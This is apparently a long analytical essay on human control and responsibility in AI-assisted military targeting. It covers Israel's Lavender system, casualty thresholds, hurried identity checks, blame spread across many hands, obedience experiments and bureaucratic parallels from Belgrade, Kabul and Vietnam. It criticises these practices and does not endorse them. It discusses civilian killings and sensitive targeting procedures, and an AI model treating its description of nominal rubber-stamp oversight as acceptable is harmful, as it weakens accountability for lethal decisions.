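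Devitt acknowledges a weakness in her analogy to advance care directives. She writes that after more than 40 years of their use, extensive evidence shows they fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because illnesses change quickly and patients can't foresee every choice. She expects war to be at least as unpredictable, though she hopes machines with a limited set of functions will be easier to plan for.

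### Facts that no advance rule contains

The main objection to advance control concerns proportionality. Whether civilian deaths are excessive depends on what a particular attack would achieve, and a commander writing a rule in October can't know that about a house his forces will bomb in November.

Article 36 wrote in its 2013 memo that the legality of an attack generally depends on the circumstances of that attack, and in its earlier paper that nobody can explain exactly where the tipping point between harm and advantage lies. Andersin argues in a Lieber Institute post that proportionality needs human judgement of the context, while the software produces statistics. Devitt accepts much of this, writing that commanders must determine for themselves what is proportionate in the circumstances, although courts compare their decisions with those of a "reasonable military commander".

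In a hypothetical case, two houses each hold a junior member of Hamas's armed wing, and a strike on either house is expected to kill eight civilians. One man will leave in the morning to fire rockets, while the other guards a warehouse that the air force has already destroyed. Because the men have the same rank and the strikes have the same estimate, a threshold of 10 civilian deaths lets an officer approve both.

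A commander could write a longer rule that allows eight deaths only if the man is about to take part in an attack and the army has no safer chance to stop him. This rule would be much better, but someone would have to find out, for each house, what the man is about to do and whether a safer chance will come. A rule that follows the law more closely requires more individual investigation and so saves less time.

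The objection has less force for some targets. If a crew is setting up a rocket launcher in an empty field, a rule written in advance can cover nearly everything that matters, but it can cover far less when the target is a family home. Article 36 itself accepted in the memo that a commander may keep control of a weapon that searches a small, fixed area for a short time, because she can know what else is there.

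### Judgement below the ceiling

Defenders of casualty thresholds can argue that a threshold is only a ceiling. It determines who may approve a strike, but that officer must still decide whether the target justifies the expected civilian deaths. American doctrine requires this judgment, and the Israeli army says it assesses each target individually.

Some accounts support this reply. In an Opinio Juris article by the war crimes researcher Christopher Elliott, Tal Mimran, the former Israeli military legal adviser, says that lawyers and commanders sometimes reject targets the software proposes. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, also describes analysts passing only some of the recommendations to a commander, but warns that outsiders can hardly verify such reports.

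Elliott doubts that there was time for much review. Israel announced that it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of the air campaign, or 36 an hour. Mimran puts the number of lawyers for the command running the war at 50 at most, and Elliott guesses from this that about ten were available for targeting at any one time. That would allow nearly 17 minutes of one lawyer's time for each target. This is little time to review a strike that could kill a family, but it is far more than 20 seconds, and some of the targets were rocket sites that the army already knew well.

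A former US military lawyer, commenting on Elliott's article, objected that a lawyer doesn't have to see every file. He had reviewed thousands himself and considered legal review good practice, but said trained commanders can apply the law without a lawyer beside them. If he is right, a shortage of lawyers proves little, and whether the reply about the ceiling holds depends on what the officers and commanders did.

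For junior suspects, the testimony weighs against meaningful human control. The officer known as A. said that proportionality did not exist in practice. Sources who explained why a name was dropped said either that the house held too many people for the limit in force or that the target did not merit an expensive bomb. Officers evidently could judge that a junior suspect was not worth much, and they used that judgement to decide which bomb he merited. Abraham's sources describe nobody who spared a house because eight deaths, though within a limit of 15, were too many for a man of that rank.

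The published testimony may not include such cases, and the reply may hold for senior targets, where the numbers were higher and generals were involved. But the army's written procedures can't settle the dispute, because it is about whether officers followed them.

### Being there and being able to disagree

In much of the public argument, people treat two claims as one: that a human was present, and that a human could have reached a different answer. The Israeli army usually defends the first claim, which its critics mostly accept, but the testimony about the 20-second check concerns the second.

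*Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, a work on road traffic that borrows the idea from the weapons debate, explains why an operator's presence is not enough. The operator may know only what the system provides, have very little time, and be swayed by how the system presents its information. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* adds that people can't be expected to supervise effectively when a system works at a pace and scale far beyond theirs.

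To reject a machine's recommendation, an officer needs the authority to refuse, information that could give him a reason to refuse, and enough time to use it. B., who described the 20-second check, seems to have had the authority, since he could reject a name when he heard a woman's voice. But if the voice belonged to a man using someone else's phone, B. had no information that would have made him stop, and more time alone would not have provided it.

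A high rejection rate would not prove that officers were exercising judgement, since they could be rejecting fighters and civilians at the same rate. To find out, the army would have to investigate samples of both the accepted and the rejected names. If civilians are equally common in both, the officers added nothing to the identity check. In the earlier invented example of a reviewer with separate evidence, 8 of the 17 names he rejected were civilians, compared with 2 of the 83 he accepted. The Israeli army has published no such comparison.

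## Who is responsible when approval is split into small steps

If an officer's check adds nothing, it is hard to say who is responsible when the army then kills people by mistake. Dividing an approval among many people can make each of them feel less responsible, and can make it harder for outsiders to show that any one of them is to blame. The term "responsibility dilution" covers both effects, but one can occur without the other. An officer may feel no responsibility for a death he is to blame for, or feel guilty about one he could not have prevented.

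### Eight people and one wrong name

Suppose that in late October 2023 a man in Gaza is using a phone that once belonged to his older brother, a junior member of Hamas's armed wing. Lavender lists him because of the phone. He lives with nine relatives, but the army estimates five. The air force bombs the house at night and kills all ten people. The strike is invented but follows the procedure officers described to Abraham and The New York Times. The entries for the generals and the aircrew are inferred from their place in the chain.

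| Person | Probably knew | Could have changed | Could plausibly deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| General who set the casualty threshold | That a limit of 20 would apply to junior suspects at home | The limit, or the targets it covered | Knowing anything about this house |
| Developer who trained Lavender | That the training data included people outside the armed wing | The data, or the warnings given to users | Knowing that officers would skip the evidence behind each name |
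| Officer who chose the suspicion cut-off | That a lower score meant weaker evidence | The cut-off | Knowing the error rate at the new setting |
| Officer who added the name to tracking | That the army bombed tracked men at home | Whether to track this man | Having approved any strike |
| Officer who made the identity check | That suspects passed their phones to relatives | How long he listened, and whether he rejected the name | Having heard anything suspicious |
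| Officer who accepted the harm estimate | That it came from a neighbourhood average | Whether to ask for a better count | Knowing that nine relatives were at home |
| Officer who approved the strike | The target's supposed rank, the estimate and the limit | Whether to refuse or ask for a fresh check | Doubting an identity that intelligence had confirmed |
| Aircrew | The coordinates, the bomb and the time | Very little, unless they saw something wrong | Knowing who lived there |

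None of these people knew that the man was a civilian, and each could point, without lying, to work that someone else was supposed to have done. The approving officer relied on the identity check, the officer who made that check relied on Lavender, and the developer could say he had built an aid for analysts who would examine the evidence themselves. Each excuse is plausible on its own, but they can't all be good, because together they depend on a careful investigation that nobody carried out.

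The people who knew about a weakness were often not the ones who needed to know. The source from Lavender's training team was bothered by the loose training data, but an officer listening for a male voice may never have heard about it.

The eight also had very unequal chances to prevent the deaths. A general who demands a second piece of evidence for each name changes thousands of strikes, and he can take an afternoon to decide, while a crew has minutes. Andersin describes another Israeli program, Fire Factory, which calculates munition loads, assigns targets to aircraft and proposes a schedule, so the house may reach the crew as one entry in a timetable.

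Responsibility could also extend to the companies whose products the army used. In +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, Matt Mahmoudi of Amnesty International warns that these companies risk liability for aiding and abetting crimes. They are further removed from the strikes than Lavender's developers, so their responsibility would depend largely on what each company knew about how the army was using its product.

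### What the officers said about their own part

One officer added about 1,200 names to the tracking system on his own initiative after the number of attacks fell. He told Abraham that this made sense to him at the time, but that in retrospect "it seems like a serious decision I made". He also said that nobody at a high level made such decisions.

He was working under general pressure for more targets, but he can't say that anyone ordered him to add these names to the list. He could foresee the result, since the army tracked these men in order to bomb them. If a tenth of the names were wrong, he exposed about 120 men with no link to Hamas, along with their families, just by adding them to the list. That may be more people than most officers who approved strikes one at a time put at risk in a week.

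Two other much-quoted statements come from B., the senior officer who made the 20-second checks. He called himself a stamp of approval, meaning that his presence made no difference to who died. This might be a reason to feel less responsible, but he was also admitting that he knew the check was almost meaningless.

B. also said that "the machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." He was explaining why he trusted statistics more than grieving soldiers like himself. He may have meant that the software spared him a judgement he didn't trust himself to make fairly, or that killing troubled him less when a machine had picked the person.

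He still felt some responsibility. Before the strike on the commander of the Shuja'iya battalion in December 2023, he and his colleagues knew they would kill more than 100 civilians, which he said crossed "some red line" for him. He reported no such reaction to the junior suspects, although approving dozens of names a day for a week could have led to far more deaths.

### Too many hands, or none

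*Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) describes the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible. Thompson thought that the usual answers, blaming whoever is at the top or blaming everyone collectively, distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each person helped to cause the outcome and whether that person acted willingly. Ignorance and compulsion can excuse someone on the second question, but only if they are genuine.

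Braham and van Hees distinguish responsibility voids from fragmented responsibility. In a void, people's combined actions lead to an outcome for which none of them is responsible. When responsibility is fragmented, some of them are responsible, but for different features of the outcome. The invented strike looks more like the fragmented kind, though it can seem like a void because nobody is responsible for the whole event. The general is responsible for accepting the deaths of families beside junior suspects, and whoever let officers skip checking the evidence behind each name is responsible for the risk of hitting the wrong man.

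The responsibility gap is a different idea, which depends on how the machine behaves. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that it may be unfair to blame anyone for what a learning machine does if its makers and users cannot predict its behaviour. Robert Sparrow applied this to weapons. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* describes a case modelled on his, in which a general sends an autonomous aircraft to attack a factory, but the aircraft bombs a column of surrendering soldiers instead. Sparrow thought it was unfair to blame the programmer or the general for a choice the machine had made, and that punishing the machine made no sense.

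Lavender is a poor fit for this theory. It launched no attacks, and the army had estimated that one name in ten would be wrong, though nobody could say in advance which ones. Someone who expects that error rate can't claim to be surprised by the errors. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch similarly told +972 Magazine that people decide how the army uses these systems.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, worried that people would blame the wrong person rather than nobody. She named theterm after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, and used it for cases in which people blame an operator who had limited control over an automated system.

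Devitt (2022) discusses an example from 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car's software had kept reclassifying her, and Uber had turned down safety settings that it thought were too sensitive. The year before, the company had cut the crew from two people to one. The operator was looking at her phone. In the criminal case, Uber escaped liability and the operator alone was blamed. She was partly at fault because she could have watched the road, but Uber had made her lapse more likely and the car less able to cope with it.

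In Gaza, the officer who made the 20-second check is the obvious candidate for a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a system's failure despite having little control over it. He was the last person to look at the name, and the best-known quotations come from officers in his role. An inquiry that punished him but ignored the general approval of Lavender's lists would misplace the blame in this way.

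### How decent people carry on

The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term moral disengagement for the ways people with ordinary moral standards set them aside. They may use euphemisms, compare what they do with something worse, pass responsibility up to a superior or spread it across a group. Abraham's sources provide examples. The one who spoke of "garbage targets" added he found bombing them more ethical than toppling high-rises for deterrence. Another said officers went ahead without being sure about a name because "statistically it's fine".

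The comparison with the high-rises may even be correct. Bandura's theory helps to explain how someone keeps going, but it doesn't establish whether his reasons are good.

Devitt places more of the responsibility on the institution. She distinguishes "bad apples", who kill civilians deliberately, and "mad apples", who have lost the ability to make decisions, from "cooked apples", decent people whom the military has put in a position where they can't act well. On her account, a person is to blame only if he understands the situation, can intervene and is free to decide. Being badly informed excuses him unless he kept himself ignorant. Cooked apples may take blame for harm they could not control, and may also suffer moral injury, the distress of having taken part in something they believe is wrong. Devitt also notes that only about 6 per cent of pilots of remotely piloted aircraft in a US Air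 Force study had post-traumatic stress disorder.

This describes B. fairly well but doesn't fit the officer who added 1,200 names, since nobody had restricted his choice. The idea could also excuse too many people. Israel's generals were under enormous pressure in October 2023 too, so if pressure excuses anyone who feels it, it also excuses the generals who passed it down. Devitt partly avoids this problem by holding military organisations responsible as well as individuals. She acknowledges that some philosophers don't think organisations can be held responsible, because they can't feel guilt.

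### Experiments on obedience and felt responsibility

In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give a man electric shocks of up to 450 volts whenever he answered a question wrongly. The shocks were fake, but the volunteers did not know that. Milgram ran more than 20 versions of the experiment, and *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) compiled the results.

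| The volunteer's part | Continued to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Read out the questions while someone else gave the shocks | 37 of 40 |
| Gave the shocks, with the man in another room | 25 of 40 |
| Held the man's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Chose the strength of each shock himself | 1 of 40 |

The first two rows differ by 30 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 13 to 47. A side task probably makes it easier to go along with harm. But the volunteers with the side task also sat beside two actors posing as fellow volunteers, whose presence may account for part of the difference.

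In the last row, where participants chose the shock level themselves, almost nobody went to the maximum. Similarly, an officer who would not have chosen a limit of 20 civilian deaths himself may accept it once a superior has set it. The parallel is loose because a threshold permits 20 deaths, while Milgram's experimenter told people to keep increasing the voltage.

Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, used real but mild shocks. Women in groups of three took turns as commander, agent and victim, and could earn five cents per shock. On average, they rated their responsibility at 89 per cent as agents who chose freely, 41 per cent as agents under orders, and 81.5 per cent as commanders.

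On this measure, whoever gives the order feels responsible. Because people may give the answer that sounds right, the researchers also used an indirect measure. People tend to perceive the delay between an action and its effect as shorter when they act voluntarily, so a longer estimate suggests that they feel less like the cause. Agents' estimates averaged 437 milliseconds when they chose freely and 487 under orders. Commanders' estimates averaged 477 when they gave the order and 475 when they only watched. Under orders, the agents' sense of causing the shock weakened, with no matching gain among the commanders.

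*Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022), a later experiment, added people who only passed on an order. They rated their responsibility at 56 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for commanders whose orders a human carried out and 82 per cent for those who commanded a robot. An officer whose superiors expect him to treat Lavender's listing as an order is in much the same position as these intermediaries. Some intermediaries disobeyed, however. Of 40 participants, 12 said they had done so on some trials, 10 of them to spare the victim a shock.

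Refusing orders may come less naturally to soldiers. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* found that officer cadets had a weaker sense of agency than civilians when they disobeyed, even when they did it to protect someone.

Software can have a similar effect by narrowing the choice. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI offered them six, four, two or one of the possible responses. Those with a single option felt less responsible for a crash than the others and decided faster. Having two options rather than six made no significant difference to how responsible they felt. Participants could also reject every option, but did so in less than 2 per cent of decisions. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), military cadets who played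 drone operators also reported feeling less responsible when an AI advised them, whether its advice was aggressive or cautious.

Other evidence points the opposite way. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which about 1,800 people read about a two-member bank team that had made a harmful mistake over a loan. Participants gave the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility, out of 100, when the other member was an AI than when it was a person, even when they imagined being that human themselves. The researchers attribute this to people seeing an AI as having little freedom to act, which makes the human look like the one who decided.

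The results are compatible if people need a real choice to feel responsible. Faas and colleagues took the choice away, while the bank scenario didn't suggest that the human lacked one. An officer who can only confirm names might therefore feel like a rubber stamp, while the public, knowing only that a human approved the strike, treats him as the person who decided. Those conditions are nearly enough to create Elish's crumple zone.

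These experiments don't explain why the officer added 1,200 names without an order. *Shock Treatment*, a critique of Milgram, may come closer. It cites historical research finding that many Nazi officials knew what they were doing, believed in it and acted on their own initiative. The crimes are not comparable in kind, but people who share an organisation's aims may go well beyond their orders in other settings too.

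### What a prosecutor would have to prove

Two war crimes in the Rome Statute could apply. One is intentionally directing an attack against civilians. The other is launching an attack in the knowledge that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the overall military advantage anticipated. (Israel has not joined the International Criminal Court, but Palestine has.)

In the invented strike, the officers believed the man was a fighter, and an honest mistake of fact can rule out the intent needed for the first crime. To prove the second, a prosecutor would have to show that the approving officer knew the toll would be clearly excessive, but the estimate in his file was five. A bad estimate therefore protects anyone who relies on it without knowing it is bad.

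This makes the 10 per cent error rate important. One source told Abraham that for junior suspects he was willing to accept the software's margin of error, to attack some people by mistake "and to live with it". He was consciously accepting a risk, which many legal systems call recklessness if the risk is unjustified.

Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough. According to the Red Cross's 1987 commentary on Additional Protocol I, "wilfully" in the Protocol's rule on attacking civilians includes recklessness but not ordinary negligence. The Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal took the same view in 2003, when it convicted the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić over the shelling and sniping of Sarajevo. But under the Rome Statute, the accused must normally mean to cause a result or know that it will happen in the ordinary course of events, which judges at the International Criminal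 Court have read as close to certainty.

The American legal scholar Jens David Ohlin argued in 2013 against widening the definition of intent to include recklessness. Commanders often foresee that a lawful attack may kill bystanders, and the wider definition would make them look much like commanders who aim at civilians. Graham also relied on the lack of criminal intent to defend the American cutoff value against the charge of war crimes. Ohlin's concern seems to apply less to a man wrongly listed as a target than to his neighbours, because the army did aim at him.

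Even the strict standard might look different to the person who approved the whole list. An officer who approves one name faces a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, which is nowhere near certainty. For 100 names, if the errors are independent, the chance that every one is right is:

0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000027, or about 1 in 38,000

The commander who allowed officers to use the lists unchecked could thus be almost certain that they would attack some civilians, although none of those officers could be certain about any one name. The defence could fairly reply that every commander in a long war knows his forces will sometimes hit the wrong person, and that no large campaign would be lawful if this knowledge were enough for guilt. The case would then depend on whether the army could feasibly have checked more carefully and whether it had good reason not to. A court that accepts recklessness as enough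 for guilt could reasonably find the commander's general approval criminal, but the same case would be difficult at the International Criminal Court.

Command responsibility may look like the natural way to reach the generals. A commander is guilty under this rule if forces under his control committed crimes, he knew or should have known, and he failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. But it requires a crime by his subordinates. If each of them honestly believed what the previous person had passed on, there may be no such crime, and the prosecutor would have to charge the generals over their own orders. (Israel could still be responsible as a state for an unlawful attack, even if no individual was guilty.)

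The political scientist Neta Crawford, whose work Devitt draws on, objects to this focus on individual intent. She separates genuine accidents from civilian deaths that follow predictably from an army's rules and procedures, and thinks armies often describe the predictable deaths as accidents. In her view, the law requires such strong proof of intent that it allows regular, large-scale killing of civilians.

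### Someone signed the number

Defenders of casualty thresholds could say that a written limit concentrates responsibility, because a superior has approved a specific number. Without a limit, hundreds of officers would each decide how many deaths to accept, and nobody might ever find out what they decided. Reporters could trace the limit of 20 because it was set in an order of 7 October 2023.

This advantage covers only part of what went wrong in the invented strike. The general accepted up to 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a member of Hamas. He did not accept the death of a man who had nothing to do with Hamas, and he never judged whether killing this target justified killing nine relatives. The approving officer can say that the general had already allowed that many deaths, while the general can say that the number was only a ceiling and the officer should have used his judgement.

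*Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) formally defines a person as responsible for an outcome if he could have prevented it, and responsibility as diffused if more than one person could have. With two decision makers, the only way to avoid diffusion is to let one of them decide alone. Most of the eight people in the invented chain could have stopped the strike, so by this definition the general's signature doesn't make him the only one responsible.

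Knowing who approved a strike may do little to settle who is responsible for it, even when no target-recommending software is involved. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed Zamarai Ahmadi, an aid worker whom the strike cell had mistaken for a threat, along with two other men and seven children. Janes named General Chris Donahue as the officer who approved it. The general who investigated said the process had probably failed at matching intelligence to a specific house and car, and the Pentagon punished nobody.

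For a signed threshold to fix responsibility, investigators would need at least these records:

- the order itself, with its author, reasons, legal advice and expiry date;
- each change to the suspicion cut-off, who made it, and the error rate at the new setting;
- who added each name to tracking, and what the identity check relied on besides the listing;
- how and when someone made the harm estimate;
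- the approving officer's reason for thinking the target worth the expected deaths;
- the strikes that officers refused;
- a post-strike assessment of who died.

Israel has not published such records, and for junior suspects the army stopped making the last kind. Other armies have gaps too. Cohen reported in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that American staff finished the first two stages of the damage assessment within a week of the Minab school strike, but leaders held off for months on ordering the third, which examines the intelligence. According to Airwars' *The UK Ministry of Defence admits it lacks tools* (2026), a British government review found that the country's systems for tracking and investigating civilian harm were missing, disused or unfit for modern war.

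Software could make record-keeping much easier. Devitt notes that Palantir has advertised a military platform that keeps a secure digital record of what operators and the AI do, though Palantir doesn't explain in its public material how users can verify the AI's output. If the log includes the approving officer's click but omits the lowered cut-off and the shouting for more targets, investigators will easily identify him but may never identify the people who gave him the list.

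## What studies of bureaucracy explain about automated target lists

An army that approves strikes through files, limits and queues is working as a bureaucracy, and scholars have studied bureaucracies for more than a century. *Kill Chain* (2026), an essay on the Minab school strike that the Guardian later ran in a revised version, applies their work to American targeting. It argues that the dispute over whether an AI chose the school distracted people from the bureaucratic question of what had happened to the procedure between detecting a target and destroying it. On this view, the casualty threshold and the target list are more bureaucratic than technological.

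If so, armies without such software should make similar mistakes, and changing the orders should matter more than changing the software. The record supports both predictions fairly well, though in Gaza the software also did something that no procedure could have done alone.

### Rules, distance and blame

In his classic early twentieth-century account of bureaucracy, the German sociologist Max Weber described offices that run on general rules, written files and a fixed hierarchy. An official applies the same rule to everyone, whatever he thinks of them. A casualty threshold fits this description closely, because any officer can apply it to any house.

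Hannah Arendt and Zygmunt Bauman asked how such offices can take part in mass murder. Arendt, a political philosopher, reported on the 1961 trial of Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, and portrayed him as a man absorbed in his job and career. Later historians found him a more committed Nazi than she had thought. Bauman, a sociologist, argued in *Modernity and the Holocaust* (1989) that an official who handles one small task, such as drawing up a railway timetable, comes to judge himself by how well he does it and loses sight of the people it affects.

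Scholars are usually careful when they apply this history to modern weapons. In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz (2023) reject any moral equivalence between Nazi genocide and autonomous weapons, and place systematic violence on a spectrum that begins with the routine and unproblematic. Avi, a veteran of Israel's Unit 8200 who publicly refused to serve in 2014, made the connection to Arendt himself. He told the London Review of Books that sitting in an office to set the parameters for civilian deaths was "the ultimate abdication of responsibility". He was reacting to press reports rather than anything he had done in this war.

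The historian Theodore Porter offers a different reason for fixed numbers in *Trust in Numbers* (1995). *Kill Chain* summarises his argument as being that organisations adopt numerical rules because they are easier to defend than personal judgement, whether or not they are more accurate. An officer who accepts eight civilian deaths under a limit of 10 can cite the limit, when he might otherwise have to explain why eight was reasonable.

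Porter's argument would explain why the Pentagon used cutoff values for years and, as far as Garlasco knew, never compared predicted deaths with actual ones. Someone who wanted accuracy would have made that comparison early. The argument is less able to explain why the Pentagon dropped the number in 2018, unless officials had concluded that a fixed number of acceptable deaths attracted more blame than it prevented.

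### What the officer used to decide

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how two Dutch agencies computerised. At the older agency, officials had once awarded student grants case by case. One department head saw a student arrive by car and decided the student could pay for his own education. Officials also gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes.

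Computers arrived in the 1960s and gradually took over the assessment. By the early 1980s the officials were still formally responsible, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's decision. After a new law in 1986, clerks only typed in the forms.

The power to decide had moved to the people who designed the system. Before a program can apply a law, someone has to decide what the law's vague terms mean, and that decision affects every applicant. Targeting in Gaza resembled the work of the Dutch grants office in the early 1980s, because in both cases an officer was formally responsible but had little left to decide.

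| Question | For a few dozen senior commanders | For junior suspects in late 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Is he a fighter? | Analysts who cross-checked the evidence | Developers who chose Lavender's training data |
| How much evidence is enough? | The same analysts and their superiors | Whoever set the suspicion cut-off |
| Who else is at home? | Officers who watched the house or traced phones | Designers of the neighbourhood estimate |
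| How many deaths are acceptable? | Commanders, case by case | Authors of the order of 7 October |
| Is he worth those deaths? | Commanders, case by case | Often nobody, by the insiders' accounts |

Military lawyers also seem to have shifted from reviewing individual strikes to approving general rules. A., the officer from a target operations room, told Abraham that the army's international law department had never before given such "sweeping approval" for so many civilian deaths. A lawyer who approves a general rule affects far more strikes than one who reviews a single file, but does not examine the individual houses to be hit.

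Bovens and Zouridis also explain which laws a computer can apply. A law in if/then form translates easily into a program. A Dutch driver who exceeds the limit by 15 kilometres an hour, for example, gets a fixed fine whatever the circumstances. A law that lists several interests and requires an official to weigh them is much harder to automate.

Proportionality requires weighing, which is the part of the decision that software handles worst. An army that adopts a casualty threshold replaces that weighing with an if/then rule that needs only a simple comparison of numbers. This seems to be the most useful idea in these theories for understanding Gaza, because it explains why a limit on deaths and a target-recommending program suit each other so well. Computers can also push organisations towards fixed rules, as when the Dutch agencies came under more pressure to standardise theirs once they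 had computers.

The comparison has limits. A driver who thought his fine was wrong could appeal, and a person would then look at the case for the first time. A Dutch court rejected the way designers had programmed the rules on students' travel expenses. A man on a target list doesn't know he is on it, and nobody can appeal on his behalf before the strike. The grants computer also worked from recorded facts such as parents' income, while Lavender's results were guesses about a fact nobody had established. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) have since extended the theory to organisations that use data science, but the original cases were much simpler than identifying a fighter.

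### The case against slow people

In passages that Abraham quotes, Yossi Sariel, the former commander of Unit 8200, described people as a bottleneck because they were too slow both at finding targets and at "decision-making to approve the targets". He complained that however many people an army assigns to the work, "you still cannot produce enough targets per day". He proposed a machine that could produce tens of thousands of targets, and said that people should still decide whether to attack.

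These aims conflict. If approval is a bottleneck and people must still give it, they have to approve targets faster or more people have to do the work. The word "enough" also suggests that the army wants a certain number of targets before it knows how many worthwhile ones exist. Against a large conventional army, there may be more tanks and missile launchers than analysts can process, and a missed launcher can kill many people. Sariel's complaint is less persuasive when the extra targets are junior men whom officers considered unimportant.

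*Kill Chain* argues that much of what reformers treat as delay is time in which someone could notice a mistake. The essay cites Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe's study of the 2003 air war in Iraq. British officers led some shifts at the coalition's command centre, and they reconsidered risks and benefits before approving a strike. Their shifts had no friendly-fire incidents and no significant collateral damage. Their slower pace may have been the reason, but the British also had stricter rules of engagement and may have handled different strikes.

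More generally, the essay argues that every formal procedure depends on people who interpret it and notice when a case doesn't fit. An organisation can't easily admit this, because its authority rests on appearing to follow rules. Reformers may then mistake the interpreting for waste and remove it.

In the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, each review of the target relied on the one before. General Wesley Clark had demanded 2,000 targets for the Kosovo war. CIA analysts had the street address of a Yugoslav supply agency but no coordinates, so they worked out a position from three outdated maps. Aircraft hit the embassy, 440 metres from the agency. The State Department knew the embassy had moved there, but the military's database did not include the change. On the night of the strike, an intelligence analyst phoned headquarters with doubts but could not name a specific concern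 about collateral damage. The strike went ahead and killed three Chinese journalists.

Minab was very similar. An entry was outdated, the correction was held elsewhere in the government, and reviewers trusted the file. The Belgrade case shows that an army can make this mistake without software that recommends targets.

*Kill Chain* also blames the speed that Maven made possible. In exercises, the 18th Airborne Corps aimed for 20 people to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, which would give each person 72 seconds per decision. The actual rate on the first day in Iran was lower, since 1,000 targets in a day is about 42 an hour. The school was visible on Google Maps. Haste may explain why nobody looked in February 2026, but it doesn't explain why the entry had stayed wrong for years.

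Software is also entering the paperwork around strikes. Scott Bade, an analyst at Eurasia Group, said in GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* that most military uses of AI are bureaucratic, because "the Pentagon is a giant office building". He mainly meant mundane uses such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance. Wood and colleagues point out that companies sell armies AI tools for navigating law, policy and doctrine. If procedures depend on people who notice when a rule doesn't fit, those tools may deserve as much scrutiny as the ones that find targets.

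### Pressure to produce targets

A soldier in the Israeli army's target-production centre told +972 Magazine that staff felt judged by their output, worked from a checklist and had no time to look deeply into a target. "It really is like a factory," he said. B., the officer who made the 20-second checks, told Abraham that superiors constantly demanded more targets and "really shouted at us". Officers described daily target numbers to Kingsley's team.

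David, a reservist who later refused to serve, told the London Review of Books that commanders turned his surveillance unit into a targeting unit once the war began. People the unit had been watching, many of whom had no part in Hamas's military operations, became possible targets. David said his commander wanted a success to show the military leadership, "so they lowered their standards." The sociologist Yagil Levy, cited in the same article, found that by the late 2010s the army was measuring success by the number of targets it generated and the percentage of assassinations it carried out.

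Three separate groups of reporters heard about this pressure from soldiers who did different jobs. Its existence is therefore one of the better-supported claims about the war, although some sources may have spoken to more than one outlet. The pressure varied by unit. Several elite units had more time to find a few senior leaders, according to Kingsley, while most units, especially those in infantry divisions preparing to invade, had very little.

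Unlike a casualty threshold, a production target sets a minimum, for the number of proposals. Suppose a unit has to propose 50 men a day and has good evidence on only 30. It can miss its number or accept 20 men on weaker evidence. If 5 per cent of the well-supported names are wrong and 40 per cent of the others, then:

wrong names per day = 30 × 0.05 + 20 × 0.40 = 1.5 + 8 = 9.5

The unit has proposed two-thirds more men and made about six times as many mistakes. A lower casualty threshold would not correct this.

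Michael Schmitt warned of a similar confusion, that officers might read the short-lived daily cap as a quota. No officer has publicly described doing so, so the danger is plausible but unconfirmed. It is more plausible in an army that was already pressing its officers for numbers, because an unused allowance could look like a lack of effort.

Critics at JINSA, the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, object that the looser Israeli rules allowed commanders to carry out certain attacks but did not require them to. That describes the orders correctly, but a superior can still ask a commander why he has proposed so few targets, and the shouting that B. described would not appear in an order.

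### Vietnam's numbers

American forces in Vietnam faced similar incentives without machine-generated target lists. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary and a former Ford executive, managed the war through statistics, most importantly the count of enemy dead. Renic and Schwarz argue that this led to a mandate to kill as many suspected enemies as possible.

In Operation Speedy Express, from December 1968 to May 1969, the Ninth Infantry Division claimed to have killed 10,899 enemies in the Mekong Delta. *A My Lai a Month* compares that figure with the 267 Americans killed and the 748 weapons captured. The Vietnam War Commemoration's *Operation SPEEDY EXPRESS Begins* gives nearly the same numbers and notes that journalists later questioned them. The division claimed almost 15 kills for each weapon it captured. Survivors may have carried off some weapons and officers may have inflated the count,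 but the ratio also makes it likely that many of the dead were unarmed civilians.

An anonymous sergeant wrote to General William Westmoreland in 1970 that the division was killing large numbers of civilians because superiors wanted high body counts. Turse, in *Civilian Killings Went Unpunished*, quotes his estimate of 1,200 to 1,500 a month. The sergeant's figures are inconsistent, since he put each of four battalions at 15 to 20 a day, which makes 60 to 80, but gave a total of 40 to 50. At the Vietnam Veterans Against the War's *Winter Soldier Investigation* (1971), a veteran named Henry testified that his unit posted a bounty for a body count after it "went dry for a long time".

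The Phoenix program is a closer parallel, because it worked from names. It was an American-supported South Vietnamese campaign to "neutralize" members of the Viet Cong's political organisation by killing them, capturing them or persuading them to change sides. In the first ten months of 1968, officials reported 11,066 neutralizations. The CIA (1968) noted that 83.5 per cent of these people had served only at village or hamlet level, and that the Viet Cong could easily replace most of them.

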